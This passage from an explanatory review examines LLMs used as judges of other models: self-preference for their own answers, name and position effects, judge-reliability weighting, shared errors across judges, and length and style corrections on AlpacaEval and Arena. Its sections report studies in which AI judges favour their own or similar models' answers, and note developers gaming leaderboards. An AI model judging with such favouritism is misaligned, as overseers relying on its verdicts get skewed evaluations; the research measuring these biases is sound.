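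The models' questions duplicated one another much more often than they matched published tests. An automatic comparison with MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test about common misconceptions) found only five close matches, one of them word for word. Models gained almost no advantage from answering their own questions, about 0.04 points on average. Only 35 of the 77 current-events questions had a definite answer that required a search. Another 19 were about events of 2023 or 2024, which the models could have learned about in training, and 23 had no definite answer.

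### What the three conditions can separate

The main ranking comes from the condition in which judges read the answers in random order and didn't see the models' names. In another condition, they saw the names and the order was still random. In a third, they saw no names but read the answers in a fixed order.

The effect of names is the difference in scores between the two random-order conditions. Better-known models tended to score higher when judges could see the names. This comparison uses only scores from other models, so it measures the effect of reputation and can't show whether a judge favours its own name.

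The effect of position is the difference between the two conditions without names. The model in the first fixed slot gained 0.39 points, and the one in the ninth lost 0.12. Because each slot held the same model throughout, another model in first place might have gained more or less. No condition combined visible names with a fixed order, so the experiment can't show whether the effects of names and position reinforce each other.

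Margalit and colleagues measure self-preference within the main condition, as a model's average score for its own answers minus the average score its peers gave them. Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did. But this difference also includes the judge's severity, or how strictly it scores everyone. A judge that gives every answer one point more than its peers do will show a one-point difference even though it treats all the models alike.

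### Peer scores and correct answers

Margalit and colleagues also ran the method on two tests with answer keys. On 264 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, the twelve models' peer scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.904 with their accuracy. On 611 GSM8K problems, the correlation was 0.873.

These results are good evidence that the panel can recognize correct answers. They don't measure agreement with human votes, because both comparisons use an answer key. The models judged under instructions to put correctness before eloquence, while Arena's voters can choose by any standard. The correlations also don't show how well the panel judges creative writing or practical advice.

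Self-scores correlated with accuracy on TruthfulQA at only 0.538, and Margalit and colleagues conclude that models judge their peers better than themselves. Differences in how strictly the models grade could alone explain much of the gap between self-scores and peer scores. Any two models' peer scores come from almost the same judges, but each self-score comes from a different judge. If models A and B answer equally well, but A gives 6 on average and B gives 8, B's self-score will be about two points higher. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval for 0.538 is also wide, from about −0.05 to 0.85. Subtracting each judge's average score before comparing would make the test fairer.

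### Strict and lenient judges

The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.609, across 66 pairs. Correlation doesn't measure severity, since a judge that always scores two points lower than another still correlates perfectly with it.

Some models graded much more harshly than others, and models with higher peer scores tended to give lower scores (a correlation of −0.685). Stronger models may have higher standards, though Margalit and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the stricter judges more accurate. A little of the correlation arises because a judge's average leaves out its own answers, so the best model grades a slightly weaker field than the others do. With twelve models, a model whose answers are one point above average grades a field 0.09 points below average.

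A judge's severity doesn't change the ranking if every judge scores every answer. Margalit and colleagues also converted the scores into wins and losses, which removes the effect of severity, and calculated Elo ratings. The Elo ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.755 with the ranking by average score, so some models' positions changed noticeably. These changes may not be due to severity, because classical Elo also gives more weight to the latest comparisons.

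### Recognition and labels

A model might favour its own answers because it recognizes them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using summaries of news articles and three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. When GPT-4 was shown its own summary beside one by another model or a person, it identified its own 73.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

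Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same relationship.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have affected both measurements. In another test, they labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of two article collections, both GPT models preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. There was no clear effect on the other collection or with Llama 2.

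Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the label from the text more cleanly in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models each chose 20 sentences from a list of 200 story ingredients, so the judges never saw a model's own wording. The judges scored the selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models', while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower.

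Most of these gaps came from differences in the quality of the selections and in how harshly the judges scored. Chae and colleagues adjusted for both and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly differed between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion falling on two neighbouring scores. Average self-preference then fell to 0.003 points.

Next they added authorship labels, half of which were false. Labelling a selection "your own" rather than another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, and the true author made no difference. All ten judges scored selections higher with the "own" label, so hiding names removes a bias. On research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

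### Familiar wording

A model could also prefer its own text without recognizing it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity because it consists of words the model was likely to choose. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared model judges with human voters on 33,000 Arena conversations. Most of the open models favoured low-perplexity answers more than the voters did, and for most of them it made little difference whether they had written those answers themselves.

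Wataoka and colleagues couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of their eight judges. GPT-4 matched the voters' choice in 94.5% of cases (1,852 of 1,960) when they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% (118 of 278) when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 52 percentage points.

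An unbiased judge could produce an even larger difference. Suppose GPT-4 writes the better answer to each of 100 prompts, but voters choose the other answer on 12 of them because of carelessness or taste. A perfect judge would pick GPT-4 every time, so it would agree with all 88 votes for GPT-4 and none of the 12 against it, a difference of 100 percentage points.

It is better to keep the answers the same and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders but never saw their own, so any favouritism was towards other models in the same family. The table shows the percentage support each family's answers received, where 50 is an even split. The last column shows how much more support a judge gave its own family than it gave the other families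 on average.

| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Difference between judges | Own family minus other families, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54 | 51 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62 | 54 | 8 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54 | 46 | 8 | 6 |
| Yi | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0 |

Qwen and Yi show about the same bias towards their own answers when each is compared with other judges on the same answers. The last column makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, as judges from other families also found. Differences in severity don't affect the comparison, because a judge that must divide one point between two answers can't be lenient to both.

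On average, the judges gave each piece of text from their own model family about twice the probability they gave text from other families. Accounting for this difference in probability reduced the measured effect of family by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim that it caused that share of the effect. The judges were older open models that reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, so the size of the bias may differ in stronger judges.

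### When a model prefers its own mistakes

It is reasonable for a model to prefer its own answer if that answer is better. Chen and colleagues looked at questions where exactly one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer on mathematics problems, that answer was right nearly 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

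The two figures are consistent because the model's own answer was rarely the wrong one. For example, if its answer is right on 96 of 100 such problems and it always chooses that answer when it is right, it also chooses its own answer on about 3.4 of the other 4. About 97% of its choices of its own answer are then correct. The 86% figure matters most for comparisons with a stronger rival, where the judge is wrong more often.

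A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, self-preference can't be the reason. For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, they followed *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and used neutral models to decide which answer was worse.

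The table gives some of their results. Each percentage is the average probability that the judge gave to the worse answer.

| Judge and test | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

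Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant. On one of the article collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 was more likely to choose another model's worse summary than its own. Large Qwen models still clearly preferred their own answers on several tests. The control could miss some bias, though, because a replacement from the judge's own family may also have familiar wording.

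Judges can still appear to favour their own answers when given precise criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve judges whether computer code would pass particular tests, then ran the code to check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. This may be mostly because GPT-5 was bad at noticing the bugs left in its code, rather than because it favoured its own work, since it had presumably fixed the bugs it could see while writing. The study didn't test this by having GPT-5 judge other models' code with bugs that were equally hard for it to notice.

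GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five other judges did on medical conversations, where many of the criteria were matters of opinion. The largest distortion for any model was about 10 points, enough to change the order of closely matched models. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on a test of following instructions but didn't eliminate it.

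Letting a judge reason before it gives a verdict is a less certain remedy. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With their control in place, Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning. Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on the instruction-following test.

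### Why hiding names may not be enough

Removing a model's name from its answer doesn't change the wording, and the answer still expresses the same opinion even after it is reworded. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five judges compare answers to questions about long passages, concentrating on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. The researchers replaced two words in that answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and chose the correct rival more often. People who compared the original and altered answers rated them equal in quality.

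Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own words. They expected self-preference to fall further, but both recognition and self-preference rose. The answers now differed mainly in what they claimed, and the judges chose the claim they agreed with.

This also casts doubt on tests of self-recognition. A model asked which of two answers it wrote may just pick the one it rates as correct, so self-recognition and self-preference could rise together even if neither causes the other. Disguising who wrote an answer cannot remove this kind of preference without changing what the answer says. A judge that gets a fact wrong will also favour other models that make the same mistake.

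### When leaving out self-scores helps

Leaving out self-scores matters most when there are few judges. If a model overrates itself by one point, its average rises by half a point with two judges but by only 0.08 with twelve. The ranking from the council of twenty models barely changed when Zhao and colleagues removed self-votes, and both Peer Rank and the six-model vote matched human judgments slightly better with self-votes included.

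The exclusion also doesn't cover related models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had two models in Agents-as-Peers, so each of those six models still received scores from the other model from its company. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a related judge gave a model an average advantage of 6.7 percentage points. One such judge among eleven would add about 0.6 points to a model's win rate, and one among three would add about 2.2.

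With scores out of ten, leaving out self-scores can create a bias against the most lenient judge, because its leniency raises every model's average except its own. If it gives two points more than the other judges, the average of each of its eleven rivals rises by 0.18 points. That is more than twice the 0.08 points it would have gained by overrating itself by a point if self-scores had counted. An analyst can use only peer scores and still avoid this bias by estimating each model's quality and each judge's severity together.

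## Judges of unequal reliability and errors they share

Pairwise verdicts remove differences in how harshly judges score, but judges also differ in how well they tell good answers from bad ones. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives every verdict the same weight, even one from a judge that is nearly guessing. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge a factor for how sharply the judge tells models apart.

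### A factor for each judge

In this model, the probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = σ(γ_k (s_i − s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the models' scores, γ_k is the judge's positive factor, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the usual Bradley–Terry curve. If every factor is 1, the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. A judge with a large factor shows a clear preference even when the scores are close, while a judge with a factor near zero picks either model about half the time, however far apart the scores are.

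In one panel of eight judges, the factors ranged from 0.046 for a small DeepSeek model to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two models are half a point apart, the formula implies that the Kimi judge prefers the better one 85% of the time, while the DeepSeek judge does so 51% of the time.

Maximum likelihood estimation fits the scores and factors together from the verdicts alone, without human labels. A model's score rises when it wins more often than predicted, and each difference between the actual and predicted result counts in proportion to the judge's factor. A judge's factor rises when the judge picks the higher-scoring model more often than predicted. Between closely matched models, the information in a verdict grows with the square of the factor, so a judge with half another's factor needs four times as many verdicts to provide the same information.

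Doubling every score and halving every factor would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Xu and colleagues fix the scale by convention, making the scores add up to zero and the factors multiply to 1. Judges in their method gain weight through their verdicts rather than by answering well, as Peer Rank and PiCO require, so they don't have to be contestants.

### More data, more confidence, same error

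Suppose model B is 2 points above model C, and model A is 1 point above C. A sharp judge with a factor of 2 compares A with C, and a blunt judge with a factor of 0.5 compares B with C. A then beats C 88% of the time, and B beats C 73% of the time. An analyst who ignores the difference between the judges will read these rates as leads of 2 points for A and 1 point for B, and wrongly rank A first.

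With 25 verdicts on each pair, the margin of error on A's supposed lead over B is about ±1.5 points, which leaves the order open. With 1,000 verdicts on each pair, it is ±0.24, and the wrong order looks certain. The extra verdicts shrink the margin but don't bring the estimate closer to the truth. Estimating the judges' factors can correct the mistake, but only if the two judges also compare some of the same pairs. Without shared pairs, the verdicts can't show whether a judge is sharp or the gap between the models is wide.

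The harm is smaller if every judge compares every pair equally often. As long as the judges differ only in sharpness, the better model still wins more than half the pooled verdicts. With enough data, equal weighting then ranks the models correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps between them wrong. Xu and colleagues drew judges and pairs evenly in their simulations, so they found this milder failure. With equal weights, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the data grew, whereas with estimated factors the coverage stayed at about 95%.

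### Arena and a mixed panel

Xu and colleagues fitted both the weighted and unweighted versions to the verdicts of ten LLM judges on Arena comparisons of 20 early chatbots. The weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking from human votes, and the unweighted ranking had 0.9699. With 20 models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation by 0.0015, so the weighted ranking is about three such swaps away from the human one and the unweighted ranking about 20. Both correlations are high partly because the models ranged widely in ability, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B.

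Weighting also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues consider a correction. But GPT-4's lead over Claude-v1 is 0.003 points, and each score has a margin of about ±0.21, so the two are tied.

Another reported benefit of weighting is greater precision, with the average confidence interval narrowing from 0.278 to 0.264 points. But the weighted scores are on a different scale, spanning 1.31 points from best to worst compared with 1.93 for the unweighted scores, so their intervals are wider relative to that spread.

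The mixed-quality experiment used two judges that Xu and colleagues had identified in advance as good and six that they considered weaker. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.8316 to 0.9212. The reference ranking came from the same weighted method, applied to all the data from a larger panel, and not from human votes. A weighted ranking from part of the data will tend to resemble a weighted ranking from all of it even if both are wrong, so the result shows that the method can recover its own full-data ranking from a poor panel.

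The two judges picked in advance got the highest factors, which is encouraging. But both come from Moonshot AI, so a shared taste could have helped them. Qwen3 235B, one of the supposedly weaker judges, came very close to the second of them (2.844 against 2.914).

### Two variants

In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a closely related method called BT-sigma. It divides the gap between two scores by a number for each judge instead of multiplying it, which is equivalent. The important difference is that BT-sigma takes as input the probability a judge assigns to each answer, so a 55% preference counts for less than a 95% one. This restricts it to models whose probabilities are available, and Qian and colleagues used eight small open models.

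SummEval contains 100 news articles, each with 16 summaries that people have rated. On this set, BT-sigma's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with the human ratings, compared with 0.494 when all judges had equal weight. Gemma 2 9B, used as the only judge, reached 0.504.

BT-sigma and the model of Xu and colleagues both assume that all judges share one underlying order of the models. A positive factor can stretch or compress the gaps between models, but it can't reverse them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, show what this assumption leaves out with an example in which one coding expert and two generalists compare three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

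| Judge | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Each generalist | −0.50 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Average of the three | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Pooled equally, A beats B in only 31% of verdicts, and more comparisons will only make B's lead look more certain. Separate factors don't help, because they can only treat the expert's preference for A as noise. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second term:

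log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k (μ_i − μ_j) + u_k (v_i − v_j)

The μ values are consensus scores. The v values place the answers on another scale, which in this example might be technical correctness, and u_k is the weight judge k gives that scale. The method can use several such scales. It shows that the expert disagrees and about what, but the consensus still puts B first because it is an average over the judges, so someone has to decide to follow the expert instead.

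The extra term helps predict verdicts that were not used in fitting. Accuracy rose from 58% with factors alone to 65% on Arena data, and from 70% to 76% on MT-Bench. On Xu and colleagues' dataset, it rose only from 61% to 62%. These figures measure how well the method predicts the judges' verdicts, not whether those verdicts are right.

The fitted terms can also reveal an unusual judge. On the Arena data, GLM-4.5-Air's judgments varied unusually strongly with the consensus but also differed from it by unusually large amounts. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a judge has a lot of influence on the result but is not necessarily a good one.

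None of this protects a ranking from a large, coordinated bias. Yu and colleagues added a source that always favoured the same group of models and supplied about as many verdicts as the rest of the panel combined. On Arena data, the new ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.17 with the extra term and 0.06 with factors alone. On the data from Xu and colleagues, the correlation was about −0.33 for all the methods.

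### When judges make the same mistakes

All three models treat the judges' verdicts as independent once the scores and the judges' own terms are known. Independence makes a panel better than its members. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 70% of the time.

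Partial overlap in errors can be even worse. Over 100 questions, the three judges make 90 errors in total. If every error is shared by exactly two judges, the majority is wrong on 45 questions and right on only 55.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. In most of the tests, the judges labeled how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and the correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. MNLI and SNLI are two sets of sentence pairs. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two answers to a prompt. For comparison, Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones.

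| Test | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The last column corrects for correlated votes in the same way as for the council of twenty models, dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors. On MNLI, r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, however many judges were added, they would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent ones.

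All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Weighting each judge's vote by its measured accuracy raised the majority's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. These results concern single verdicts, not rankings of models.

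When judges share errors, a method that assumes they are independent counts the same opinion several times. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time, and nine prefer A while one prefers B. If the judges are independent, each vote multiplies the odds in favor of its choice by 7/3, so A's eight-vote lead gives odds of (7/3)⁸, about 880 to 1, that A is better. If the nine are copies of one another, they should count as one vote, and the odds are even.

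*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that treats judges' errors as independent can keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges are added, even when each judge is right more often than not. In the paper's example, the judges occasionally all choose the wrong answer together, and the method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence. A method that accounts for when judges tend to err together can avoid nearly all of these errors, but it has to learn that pattern first.

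### How much models' errors overlap

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

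Accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. If the key is wrong and two good models both give the correct answer, they appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. If this judge is right on 80% of questions, a perfect model scores only 80%, because it loses a point wherever the judge is wrong. A weaker model gains points where it makes the same mistakes as the judge. Judges therefore tended to overrate models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones, which narrows the gaps at the top of a ranking.

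Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured each model's similarity to each judge by how often the two gave the same answers on a multiple-choice version of the questions, beyond the agreement expected by chance from their accuracies. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

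In the same study, Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. They warn that panels of judges could become less useful as models improve.

### Agreement on the best answers

Judges that share many errors can still disagree about good answers. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had an average correlation of 0.72. They also tended to agree less about the answers of better models (the correlation between model quality and agreement was −0.51).

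Song and colleagues argue that judges rely on surface features such as formatting and a confident tone, which are enough to identify bad answers but not to compare good ones. In one example, judges gave scores above 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a private tutoring company in China and missed that a 2021 policy had banned that kind of business. When the judges had to recall background knowledge on the subject before scoring, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

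The lower agreement on good models may have a simpler explanation. When all the answers are about equally good, small differences between judges lower the correlation more. The same should happen when all the answers are equally bad, and Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, which had the lowest average score (1.2 out of 10), also had one of the two lowest levels of agreement. Song and colleagues had no human ratings of the answers, so they can't tell whether the judges became more accurate when they agreed less.

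### How a biased judge passes for a reliable one

A judge's factor measures how well its verdicts fit the estimated ranking, and Xu and colleagues caution that it doesn't measure correctness. If most of a panel rewards long answers, the scores will follow length and those judges will get large factors. A judge that looks only at correctness will then seem to choose at random, so its factor will fall towards zero. The DeepSeek judge's factor of 0.046 could mean that it was guessing, or that it ranked the models by something the others ignored. Repeating its comparisons would help distinguish these, since a judge that guesses will often contradict itself.

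Weighting judges by their estimated reliability can let one biased judge reverse a correct ranking. Suppose the better of two models writes shorter answers. Four judges each prefer the better model 62% of the time, and a fifth prefers the wordier one 90% of the time. With equal weights, the better model wins 51.6% of the verdicts. The judge-aware model has to fit one order to all five judges, and it treats those that don't fit as guessing at random. Compared with assuming that all five guess, putting the better model first raises the log-likelihood by 0.12 for every five verdicts, while putting the wordier model first raises it by 0.37. The judge-aware model therefore ranks the wordier model first, because the fifth judge's preference is so much stronger than the other four.

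BT-sigma's results suggest that its reliability estimates track consistency more closely than agreement with people. On SummEval, the judges' estimated reliability correlated at 0.90 with how rarely their preferences formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), but only at 0.72 with how well they matched human ratings. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, even when the longer answer is worse. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that BT-sigma can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority, the same limit that Afrin and Shihab proved for numerical scores.

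### What mixed model families can repair

Choosing judges from different companies reduces the effect of each model family's preference for its own answers, but it does much less to correct for mistakes and preferences that most models share.

In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel fell from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

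Another approach is to estimate the shared biases and remove them. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that quality is one of several hidden factors that drive the judges' scores. Their method separates these factors by analyzing how the scores rise and fall together, then keeps only the one it identifies as quality. On a set of peer reviews, one of the other factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, so it probably reflected length bias.

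With panels of small judges, one version of CARE matched 58.0% of human votes on Arena data, compared with 51.7% for a majority vote and 55.1% for a plain average. On SHP, another set of human preferences, the same version did worse than a majority vote (54.3% against 62.6%), while a second version did better (69.5%). A user without human labels would have trouble knowing which version to trust.

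CARE also has to identify which factor is quality. By default, it picks the one that accounts for most of what the judges have in common. If the judges agree more about length than about quality, it will keep length and discard quality. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest using human ratings of a small set of answers to identify the right factor.

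## How sound Arena's human votes are as a yardstick

When model judges share a bias, researchers can't detect it from the verdicts alone, so they compare the judges' rankings with human votes, usually Arena's. But Arena's voters also have biases. They can vote without checking an answer, and AI companies have good reason to build models that please them.

### Voters and experts

LMSYS's 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* tested the quality of the site's votes, which then numbered about 240,000 from 90,000 people. Berkeley graduate students acted as experts and re-judged 160 battles from each of two pairs of models. They judged the answers without knowing which models had written them, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

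| Who agrees with whom | GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voter and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Arena voter and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Arena voter and GPT-4 as judge | 75.6% | 75.6% |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. Voters agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other, which LMSYS attributed mostly to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

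The agreement rates are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles. It took 81.2% of the votes against Llama 2 13B and 89.4% of the first expert's verdicts. Leaving ties aside, a voter and an expert who picked GPT-4 Turbo at random at those rates would agree 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75% of the time, slightly more than the 72.8% observed.

The win rates are more reassuring. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in both pairings, as the experts did, though its win rate was 6 to 13 points lower among voters. Careless votes would produce such a gap. But neither pairing was close, so the test can't show how well voters tell the leading models apart.

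Arena is now far larger, with more than 10 million votes collected by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove a preference that most voters share. Arena's business is selling detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies, so it now ranks some of its own customers.

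### Correcting a judge for length

Researchers have studied the preference for longer answers more than any other, and they studied it first in model judges. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

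Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what this win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted the judge's verdicts with a regression that has three terms:

log-odds that the judge prefers model m to baseline b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The first term is the difference in general quality. In the second, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the effect of length on model m's results. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted win rates over all the instructions.

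Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, its φ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the third term, the log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which is a win rate of 59%. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate is 40%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The range narrowed less for other models. The win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% before and from 21.6% to 33.8% after, nearly as wide a spread. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real quality, because a detailed answer can be more useful than a terse one.

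Correcting for answer length raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the gain falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking itself was not corrected for length, so it still reflected any preference voters had for long answers. Apparently, either GPT-4 Turbo favored long answers more than the voters did, or developers had exploited this bias more in GPT-4 Turbo than in the voters. Developers have gamed automatic leaderboards in ways that would probably not have worked as well on people.

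The method can go wrong for a model that always writes at about the same length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the model's other qualities, so the model's equal-length win rate is an extrapolation.

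### Arena's style control

LMSYS applied the same idea to human votes in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added four features to Arena's Bradley–Terry calculation: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature enters as

(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

and is then put on a standard scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Unlike AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate length effect for each model, Arena estimates one effect for all of them.

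Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these measures were scaled to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

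The table shows how some models' ranks changed.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

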